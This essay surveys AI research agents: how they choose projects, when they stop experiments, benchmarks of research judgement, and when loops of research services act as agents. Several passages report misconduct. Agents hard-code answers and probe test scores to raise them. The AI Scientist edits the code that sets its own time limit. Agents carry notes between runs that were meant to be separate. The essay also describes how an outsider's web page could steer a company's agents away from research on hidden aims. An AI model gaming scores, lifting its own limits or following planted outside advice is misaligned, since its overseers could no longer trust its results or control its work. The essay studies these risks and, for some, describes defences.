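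*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes experiments by Averroes Labs on how to spread agents out. When 120 agents each chose an AI safety project, they overlapped as much as if they had spread evenly across about 60 projects. A different procedure raised that figure to about 890. Because 120 agents can't occupy 890 projects, the figures are best read as the odds that two agents would pick the same project, about 1 in 60 and 1 in 890. Among the 7,140 possible pairs of agents, that means about 119 matches with the first procedure and 8 with the second.

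The procedure is a weighted lottery. The agent divides its field into five to ten options, writes down two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how promising its examples look. It then uses a real random number generator to draw one option, divides that option further, and repeats until it has a single project. The draw makes the difference, because agents that listed the options and then took their favourite did not clearly spread their choices more widely than agents without instructions.

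The lottery sometimes gives an agent a project that it rated below others, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value is lost as a result. A simple example shows when the lottery would still be worthwhile. Suppose ten agents can choose among 20 projects, one worth 10 and the others worth 5 each, and that doing a project twice adds nothing. If all ten agents choose the best project, the total is 10. If each draws at random with equal weights, they cover about eight different projects, worth 42 on average. A company that controls all ten agents could raise the total to 55 by giving each a different project. So the lottery is most useful when agents have no information about each other's choices, such as when they belong to rival companies or separate research groups.

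Averroes Labs also tested whether agents would adopt the procedure from a web page. It placed a link to an open letter in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction, and tried about 50 versions of the letter. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the procedure from 4 out of 20 to 15 out of 16. Agents tended to skip the letter when it gave orders but were much more willing to take advice. OpenAI's agents often objected that a web page had no authority over their task.

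This letter was harmless, and its author and purpose were stated openly. But an outsider could use the same technique to influence what a company's agents work on, without access to the company or its models. Someone who wanted less research on hidden aims could publish friendly advice on choosing projects and take all its examples from other subjects. A company can reduce the risk by having its proposal service read from a fixed collection of papers, as the agents in *IdeaTaste* did, and by recording what the service read before each proposal.

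## Deciding to continue, change or abandon a direction

Once a project has started, each result raises the question of whether to continue, try another approach or drop the problem. A failed run is hard to interpret, because the idea may be bad or the team may have carried it out badly. Suppose the team with the contract problem trains a model on long documents with questions about the early pages, and the model does no better than before. The team can't tell from the score whether such questions don't teach a model to keep track of definitions, or whether a bug cut off every document after ten pages, so the model never had to remember anything for long.

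### How many failures are enough

Suppose the team gives its approach a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that it can solve the problem if the team gets the details right. A sound approach still fails in 60% of runs, and an unsound one always fails. Each run costs 5, and success pays 100. After *n* failures, the chance that the approach is sound is

0.3 × 0.6<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.3 × 0.6<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.7)

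A sound approach has a 40% chance of earning the 100, so the next run is worth 40 times this figure, before its cost.

| Failures so far | Chance that the approach is sound | Expected payoff of the next run | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 13% | 5.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | −1.6 |

The team should therefore stop after the third failure. Each further failure would lower the payoff again, so the team has no reason to accept a loss on the fourth run in the hope of a better fifth. The whole plan is worth 10.1 on average. When the team stops, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that it is abandoning a sound approach.

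The cost of a run is the easiest input to find. The team can estimate the failure rate by reproducing methods that already work elsewhere and counting how many attempts fail. The payoff depends on what the company wants. The 30% estimate takes the most judgement, because nobody has a record of results for an untried approach. It also makes a large difference to the decision. At 10% the team shouldn't start, at 50% it should stop after four failures, and at 80% it should stop after seven.

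The decision also depends on what else the team could do. If it could use each run on another project for an average net gain of 3, it should abandon this one after the second failure. When the projects are independent, the team can use index rules to make this comparison systematically.

The team can do better by examining its failures instead of only counting them. Suppose that bugs cause all the failures of sound approaches, that they are just as common in runs of unsound ones, and that a careful check always finds them. A run with a bug is then no evidence about the approach, so the team should fix the bug and try again, even after ten such runs. A single failure without a bug proves that the approach is unsound. If checks used no resources, the plan would be worth 17.5 instead of 10.1. Checking every failure is worthwhile as long as a check uses less than about two-thirds of the resources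 of a run.

A researcher who always trusts the data will sometimes give up on a correct idea because of an unnoticed bug, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever decides whether to keep debugging by relying on a "top-down belief" about how AI has to work, which he bases on simplicity, beauty and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. He said this belief "sustains you when the experiments contradict you".

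The calculation represents such a belief as a high starting probability. A researcher who starts at 80% will continue until the seventh failure. If the true chance is 30%, that plan is worth only 1.0 instead of 10.1. Sutskever's successes suggest that his beliefs have often been good, but interviewers seldom ask advice from researchers who held just as firmly to a wrong idea.

### Measuring the decisions between experiments

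TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, tests how well models make decisions as results come in. As described above, a Researcher plans experiments and a Coder runs them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it has no information about whether the Researcher is a model or a person. One monitoring model rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code. Another stops the Coder from passing on advice or hidden test scores. Separating the jobs seems to have done little to reduce the Researcher's performance, since Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs.

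The eight tasks are secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. They range from selecting training data to making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small model. All nine languages count equally, although the collection contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. The Researcher has 40 hours on one graphics processor and gets a validation score for each attempt, but the final result comes from a separate hidden test.

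Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the baseline, so a model with a multiplier of 1 is probably better than a typical expert in the group.

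Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the baseline's compute to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results vary greatly between tasks and the model refused to do one of the eight. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The forecasts of automated taste discussed earlier are based on this speed-up.

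Final scores have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, the models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration, and Opus 5.5 averages 1.14. The newest models therefore mostly reach a good result sooner and don't go far beyond it.

AI tools also benefit from a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. The experts never worked without a score, so the test also doesn't show whether people would have coped better. If the drop is real, it matters for decisions about stopping, because a team without a score must first work out what counts as failure. Both models built their own tests in almost every run,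 but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify how original the work was in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. All of them tuned, combined or modified published methods. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned versions of known recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% modified a component. Changing direction in TasteVal therefore meant switching to methods with a published record, which makes the starting probability easier to judge than it would be for a new idea.

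### When models end an experiment

The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a training run, which makes it easier to continue with a bad approach after a lucky result. In the earlier calculation, if an unsound approach appears to succeed in 10% of runs, one apparent success raises the chance that the approach is sound from 30% to only 63%. A second success with a new seed raises it to 87%.

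The experts also abandoned more experiments midway.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Opus 5.0, made to think longer | 2.11 | 22.9 | 3.4 |

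Part of the difference comes from how they worked. The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each and usually cancelled only when it found a bug. The experts also monitored the Coder more closely. A Researcher can ask a separate model about the Coder's progress, and the experts asked a median of 28 questions per run. In the 69% of model runs that included any questions, the median was four.

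Rarely cancelling experiments isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-6 Astra cancelled almost none and still seems to have used compute more efficiently than the best experts. An experiment that is going badly may be worth finishing if the result will rule out a whole group of ideas.

The last row of the table is a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Before an experiment, it often predicted numerical results and listed the conditions under which it would stop. It cancelled almost three times as many experiments as the ordinary version. In a comparison on six tasks, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version, but its total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. It also searched the literature more widely,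 so any gain may not be due to the stopping conditions.

Deciding whether to run another experiment depends partly on predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model read the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same run, then predicted the next score. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the maximum that random variation allows.

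TasteVal doesn't test how well a model judges when to give up on a problem, because the Researcher has to use its entire budget. In 57% of Fable 5.1's runs, the last 10 of the 40 hours brought no improvement. A Researcher that predicted this could have saved a quarter of its compute for another project, but TasteVal gives no credit for that.

### Giving up too early and holding on too long

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' decisions over a whole project. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and extra credit for graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and firmly rejected both.

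Both agents began with directions much like the authors' own, but gave up on their best ideas too early. They rejected these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and within ten hours they had dropped their most ambitious goals. They then kept to their remaining ideas for too long. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

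The first mistake was to overrate a weak test. If sound ideas would fail such a small test 90% of the time, an idea with a 30% chance of being sound still has a 28% chance after one failure. The authors had spent months on similar directions, so a few hours of small experiments could hardly show whether this one was sound.

The agents made the second mistake despite warnings. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the authors later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

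Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were reviewing an AI's attempt at a question they had already answered in their own way. Newer models may do better, but nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that agents in Station, an environment for automated research, commonly abandon directions too soon or persist with them too long. One of Station's prompts calls for a review of an agent's experiments over the last 50 time steps, to check whether the agent has been switching direction after a few failures it didn't understand or endlessly studying a method that doesn't work. The review ends with a "pivot policy" for that agent to save in its private memory and follow. Fitting the policy to the agent makes sense,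 because a general rule such as "never give up before the tenth failure" would help agents that switch too soon but harm those that persist too long.

An agent can also stop without having judged the direction. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis and a way to refute it, said it was ready for its next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds without running anything. It was supposed to carry out the whole study, though stopping there would have been correct if its job had been only to write proposals.

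### Better next steps after a wrong turn

Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on individual decisions within a project. It examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave each model only the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. This judge rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time. It rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64% of the time.

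Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen poorly, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently take the right step 80% of the time. The model will still be right 80% of the time when the researcher is wrong, so it will seem far superior at those moments, but it can never do better when the researcher is right. Under the same assumptions, a model that wins at 64% of the detours takes the right step only 64% of the time overall, which is worse than the researcher's 80%.

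Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, mainly to check whether the judge was biased, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds and a fraction *d* were detours, Mythos Preview would win 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of the time, which is more than half only if *d* is above 68%. Researchers who went wrong that often would make little progress, though many real decisions fall somewhere between the two kinds.

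The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same 129 moments, so how those moments were selected can't explain it. But Anthropic included only sessions that eventually recovered, which leaves out investigations that never did, where the best decision may have been to give up. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in some judgements, including knowing when an approach is a dead end.

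Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, applied a similar method to agents' own mistakes. They searched records of agents at work for forks, points where two directions were open and one later proved better. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that went different ways. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent took one route, failed and then succeeded with another. The resulting test has 502 forks, 390 from programming and 112 from AI research. For each one, a model reads the record up to the fork and chooses a direction.

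In one of the research forks, an agent had to repair a language model after someone had corrupted its table of word representations. The agent noticed that the numbers in the table were too small. It could try a finer range of scaling factors, or retrain the table and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The attempt that retrained the table reduced the model's error score from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the one that kept adjusting the scale only reduced it to 10.1.

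GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score, 59.7%. Like Wen and colleagues with their pairs, Pan and colleagues asked about each fork in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy depended heavily on where the deciding evidence was.

| What shows which direction is better | Forks | Average accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A fact already in the record | 158 | 62% |
| Hints in the record, taken together | 219 | 43% |
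| The first result after the fork | 56 | 32% |
| Further work after the fork | 69 | 21% |

When the choice depended on the results of further work, the models did no better than guessing, though an excellent researcher might not do much better without those results. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Longer thinking may have helped Opus 5.0 more in TasteVal because the model could use the time to plan tests and decide when to end them, not just guess their results.

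This test also selects for difficult moments. Pan and colleagues removed forks that four other models could all answer from the two options alone, and forks taken from a single attempt appear only where the agent first went wrong. The records of AI research come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they show older agents' mistakes. Both options at each fork continue the task, so dropping it is never a possible answer.

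### One query or the whole history

A ranking service could handle each decision about stopping as a one-off query. It would read about a project, recommend continuing, changing or abandoning it, and keep no record of it. In the first calculation, the only history the service needs is the number of failures. Without that number, it would start again from 30% at every quarterly review and order three more runs, so an unsound approach would use 12 runs in a year, at a cost of 60 instead of 15.

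If bugs may be involved, the service also needs the logs, and it has to recognise a dead end from what it reads. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in a small group of tasks on independent judgement, which also covers disagreeing with instructions. Scores on the group ranged from 46% to 77%, but both of those scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with different software around the model. They are therefore weak evidence of how well any model can tell when to abandon a direction.

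The forks in Pan and colleagues' test are also one-off queries, since the models that answered had not done the work themselves. The models did best when the record contained a decisive fact. Where the evidence didn't exist yet, an agent that had worked on the project from the start would have lacked it too. The test doesn't show whether such an agent would have noticed more in the same record than a newcomer.

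TasteVal offers weak evidence that complete recall isn't always necessary. In preliminary tests, models did as well with a context limit of 200,000 tokens as with much longer limits, up to about a million. But a TasteVal run lasts days and includes about two dozen experiments. In a two-year project, the reason for an early choice may matter long after it is no longer in the model's context.

A separate model can supply some of the judgement. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on the reasoning of a copy that had been told which direction worked. Its accuracy in choosing between directions on new programming tasks rose from 30% to 48%. Another model's success rate on 41 programming tasks rose from 15% to 34% when it received the small model's advice beforehand, compared with 39% when all the advice was correct. However, the advice concerned choices that had come up in earlier attempts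 at the same tasks, and a team working on a new research question has no such record of the choices it will face.

Having the whole history can even be a disadvantage if it makes an agent defend its earlier choices. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the reviewers found serious faults, but the agent that had written the paper decided what to do about them. A company could instead send such reviews to a manager who can end the project. It would first need to check that the reviewers accept good work, because a reviewer that rejects everything can't help the manager decide when to stop.

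A team's reasons for believing in an approach despite its failures are the hardest thing to hand over. If the team on the contract problem thinks its method has to work, a fresh service needs those reasons, or it will treat the third failure like any other. The team can write them down at the start, along with a rule such as "stop after three failures unless the logs show a bug", which a service with no memory could apply from the record. The service would still have to use judgement when a result suggests something the team hadn't considered, for instance that the model can recall the definition but the test questions are ambiguous.

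## Whether a loop of research services becomes an agent

A company that trusted its services could connect them, so that each one takes the output of the one before it and the results of every experiment go back to the first. The chain could run for years, even though no single service would run for more than a few hours. Drexler and Ngo saw that such a combination might behave like an agent, and people have since built several systems of this kind.

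Four questions turn the definition of an agent into things an outsider can check:

- Who set the goal?
- Who picks the subgoals, meaning the intermediate questions and experiments?
- Who commits resources, such as compute and staff?
- What ends the work?

Suppose the company with the contract problem runs its survey, proposal, prediction and ranking services every night instead of every quarter, and a simple rule starts the top project each morning. People wrote the ranking service's criteria, and the service starts no projects and stops once it delivers its list. The other services are much the same. People also set the goal of the whole chain, but the chain picks each day's experiment based on the last one, uses compute without anyone's approval, and runs until somebody switches it off.

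The chain is an agent by the definition used so far, although none of its parts is. It's unusual because its goal is stored in a file that people can read and rewrite, and because no part of it has a reason to protect the chain.

### A model that only answers questions

Among existing systems, the small language model in *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) decides the least. It reads a written summary of a project, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It handles 24 types of question, including whether the evidence is sufficient, when to involve a person, and whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, keeps no memory and can't run anything.

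The small model chose the right answer 89% of the time on test cases covering ten of the 24 types, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The figures were 97% and 26% for deciding whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a project. But a program generated the cases and their answers from explicit rules, and only the small model had trained on examples of those rules. When another model answered 60 cases from an earlier version of the test blind, it matched the rules 25% of the time, about as often as chance. The test therefore shows that a small model can learn a policy for dropping projects, but not that the policy is good. Such a model could still help a company that already has a policy and wants to apply it consistently.

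Zeng and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, a loop around the model. A program picks a type of question, the model answers it, and uncertain answers go to a stronger model or a person. The program then carries out the chosen action, adds the result to the summary and starts again. In this loop, the model's answers determine which experiments run. Because the 24 question types include whether an agent should continue or stop, the model's answers could also determine when the loop ends, unless the company reserves that question for a person.

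### Hypotheses for people to test

Google's Co-Scientist makes many more decisions, but people decide what happens in the laboratory. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and agents based on Google's Gemini models propose hypotheses, review them and compare them in pairs (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Each comparison changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, which are scores calculated with a method borrowed from chess, and another agent tries to improve the top-rated hypotheses. A Supervisor agent divides the compute among the others and judges when the run is complete. The system therefore picks its own subgoals during a run, though no single agent does all of this work.

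In one test, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat an aggressive leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 candidates to test in the laboratory, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells. In a second search, limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease, experts chose three candidates and one showed a clear effect. The experts deserve some of the credit for these results, but nobody knows how much, because the candidates they rejected were not tested.

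Co-Scientist's own ratings are weaker evidence because they come from the system's own debates, though they rose steadily during runs on 203 research goals. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three other models on 11 goals, it came first with an average rank of 2.36, a narrow lead given that the average rank among four systems is always 2.5.

Gottweis and colleagues suggest that Co-Scientist could eventually connect to automated laboratories, which would test its hypotheses and return the results. The system would then commit laboratory time as well as compute, even if its agents stayed the same.

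### A loop with a fixed score

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler system in March 2026. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a person writes a file of instructions, and a coding agent edits a single program that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts five minutes. The agent keeps a change if the model predicts unseen text better than before, and otherwise discards it. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

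Critics told Karpathy that automated searches had worked this way for years. Those searches also had a fixed score and a budget, but they mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary rules to choose the next trial. Karpathy replied that a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The loop is old, but it becomes much more like an agent when a capable model picks the subgoals.

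Each experiment ends after five minutes, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop as continuing indefinitely. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses a similar loop to search for models that are easy to interpret, tells its agent not to ask whether to continue and to "run until manually stopped". This persistence came from instructions that people wrote, not from training, where critics of services fear it might develop.

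However, written instructions don't fully determine what an agent does. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave the same loop to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The task was to write software that uses an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour, and was supposed to stop a run early after about 15 experiments without improvement.

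Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, well within the hour. At most four of them had failed to improve the score, so none of the written rules required it to stop. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reduced the error about ten times further, largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into its program, which the instructions didn't forbid. People had set the score, but each agent in effect decided what the score was for and when the work was good enough.

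Askarbekuly and colleagues then hid the expected answers, set aside some recordings for a final test and told both agents about the test. The memorised answers disappeared. Codex now made fewer errors than Claude Code in identifying and dividing the verses on the new recordings, although in one run it mistook ordinary speech for recitation. The number of experiments Codex ran doesn't explain this lead, because a run that stopped after eight did about as well on that measure as runs of 20 and 22. The extra experiments improved the score on the practice recordings but not on new ones. The best program has replaced one the team had developed by hand over several months.

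The agents also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, and a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared database of code versions. Nobody had asked them to do this. The researchers discarded the affected runs and gave each new one a fresh copy of the files with nothing else on the disk. A company that relies on its services carrying nothing over between runs would have to check for such connections.

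### Agents that choose every experiment

The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project decided more than those in Karpathy's loop. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, storage for code and a remote server that scored their methods. People chose the problem, the score and a vague starting direction for each copy, and left the rest to the agents. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% two people had recovered.

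The project bears on Ngo's doubt that anyone can divide research among services without making it worse. Agents did worse when they had to propose an idea, plan, write code, test and analyse in that order than when they had no fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment first and start full training only if the idea still looked promising. They did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because they used compute on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after an early bad result.

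That pool resembles the output of a proposal service, so this is evidence against separating proposals from experiments. It comes from development logs, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues didn't confirm it at full scale. But TasteVal's split between a Researcher and a Coder seems to have done little harm. It's plausible that a company can separate the planning of an experiment from the coding with little loss, but loses a lot if it separates an idea from its first result. People can still assign the broad directions, which helped in this study. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the two human researchers.

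Anthropic also suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Suppose a researcher with good taste tries four ideas, each with a 30% chance of working, and a group of agents tries 100 ideas, each with a 5% chance. If the ideas are independent, the researcher has a 76% chance of finding at least one that works, and the agents have a 99% chance. The group then performs as if it had excellent taste, although none of its members has it. This requires a score that can identify the best idea and experiments quick enough to run 100 times, which rules out projects that take a year.

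A high score also doesn't always mean that a loop has met its goal. Some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers caught such tricks and disqualified the results, but they hadn't predicted any of them. People can restrain a loop by setting its goal only as long as they can tell when it scores well without meeting that goal.

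The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, covers the most stages of research. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues describe a system that creates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. They call it a pipeline, while Sakana AI describes its original vision for the system as an agent, so the labels don't help classify it. The paper describes two modes. In one, people supply a topic and starting code. In the other, the system explores more widely without a template.

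An earlier paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), says that its system could in principle run in an open-ended loop. The system adds each finished idea and its review to an archive, which it can use to generate the next ideas. People would then set little more than the field and the standard for a good paper.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a sandbox with a time limit on each run restrained the 2024 system, which still produced hundreds of papers in a week. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, so a time limit does little good if the system can edit the file that sets it.

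### Parts that stop and wholes that continue

| System | Who set the goal | Who picks the subgoals | Who commits resources | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model on its own | People | Nobody, since it answers one question | Nobody | Its answer |
| Co-Scientist | The scientist | The system | The system for compute, experts for the laboratory | The Supervisor agent |
| Autoresearch | People, as one score | The agent | The agent, five minutes at a time | A person |
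| Weak-to-strong researchers | People, as a problem and a score | The agents | The agents, within the study | The end of the study |
| The AI Scientist in an open-ended loop | People, in outline | The system | The system, within time limits | Nothing built into the loop |

People set the goal in every case, and the system picks the subgoals in all but the first. The cases differ most in who commits resources and what ends the work, and a company can change both without modifying the models. A manager could turn Co-Scientist into something close to autoresearch by connecting it to a laboratory, or turn autoresearch into a bounded service by adding a line that stops it after 100 experiments.

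A research loop can act as an agent even when each part has a narrow role. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop that divides the search among specialists and runs without human intervention. The loop improved all three training programs it started from. This is close to Drexler's division of labour, but the loop still chose its own experiments and revised them as results arrived. A separate evaluator measured the results, so the specialists couldn't change what counted as success.

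It also doesn't matter much whether a model runs continuously. In an example from *Athanor* (2026), an agent researching how to train language models had set a program to watch a training log and wake it when something happened. Twelve hours into the work, a test result woke it. It checked how many of the model's cut-off answers had got stuck repeating themselves, rewrote the code that generates answers during training, and stopped a job that had been running for 2 hours and 40 minutes. The agent was inactive while it waited, but the work continued through the watching program, the log and the saved files.

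To judge whether a set of services amounts to an agent, an inspector should check what persists between runs, what can start the next run, and who can change the goal. In Karpathy's system, people edit the instructions that guide the research, and he expects them to look for the version that produces the fastest progress. If a company gave that search to another AI system, people would no longer write the instructions, only set a goal for improving them.

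### An adviser without goals

In 2025, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding agents altogether by building a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain the world, not to please people or bring about any outcome. It could help human researchers and also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's planned action would do harm.

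Such a system could advise on experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty. In the earlier example, exactly one of two fixes for the contract problem works, and a test shows which. The test reduces the uncertainty by one bit, the information in one fair coin toss, at a cost of 2. Trying one of the fixes would provide the same information at a cost of 15. An adviser that compared information per unit of cost would recommend the test, which had ranked last when the options were scored separately. People would still have to specify that they wanted to know about the contracts.

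The adviser would pick no subgoals beyond the question, commit no resources and stop once it had answered. But a company could connect it to a rule that always runs the most informative experiment, which would create another loop like the nightly chain. A Scientist AI would still be a safer part of that loop than a model that has learned to persist, because it would have no aim of its own. Bengio's proposal is a design, so we don't yet know whether developers can train a very capable system this way and keep it competitive with agents.

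### What a ranker without goals can do

A system can steer research badly even if it is called a tool. Suppose the company ranks proposals every quarter and funds the top tenth. Its ranker is perfect except that it scores every project on detecting hidden aims half a standard deviation too low, perhaps because the training data contained few successful ones. If the projects' values follow a bell curve, the company will fund fewer than 4% of these projects instead of 10%.

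The bias would take a long time to notice. With three proposals on hidden aims a quarter, an unbiased ranker would fund none of them in 28% of years, and the biased one in 63%. A year without any research on hidden aims is therefore weak evidence of bias. The bias also doesn't average out as random mistakes do, because it pushes in the same direction every quarter and at every company that uses the same model. Gottweis and colleagues mention the risk that systems like theirs could make research directions more alike.

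Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety research even if none of them is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and that humans systematically misjudge, and they count steering a body of research as one. Other sciences often correct such errors by trying again, but an error in safety research could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

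Such errors may be harder to find when AI systems make them than when people do. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make, and reviewers will have far more research to check. Capabilities research suffers less, because researchers can soon see from the scores that a training method doesn't work. The same ranker could therefore get steadily better at choosing projects on training speed while remaining poor at judging projects on hidden aims.

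Individually sound choices can also produce a bad body of research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the safety of the next model but share an assumption. Suppose the company starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that a safe model would pass every study while a scheming one would pass each with 50% probability. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistake and would pass any model, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. A service that scores studies one at a time could easily choose ten that share an assumption, because the most popular method might score well every time.

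The difference between a biased ranker and an agent with its own aims matters most when the company tries to correct the problem. If the company reserves a tenth of its compute for research into hidden aims, as suggested earlier, the ranker compares these projects only with each other, so a bias that marks them all down equally has no effect. An agent that wanted to avoid detection could still fill the reserved tenth with useless projects.

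A ranker that had learned to favour whatever looks convincing to reviewers might choose much the same projects as an agent with something to hide. But the company could find the ranker's fault by testing it on old proposals whose results the company knows and which were not in the ranker's training data. A ranker without goals has no reason to treat these differently from new proposals, whereas the agent might recognise the test and rank them honestly.
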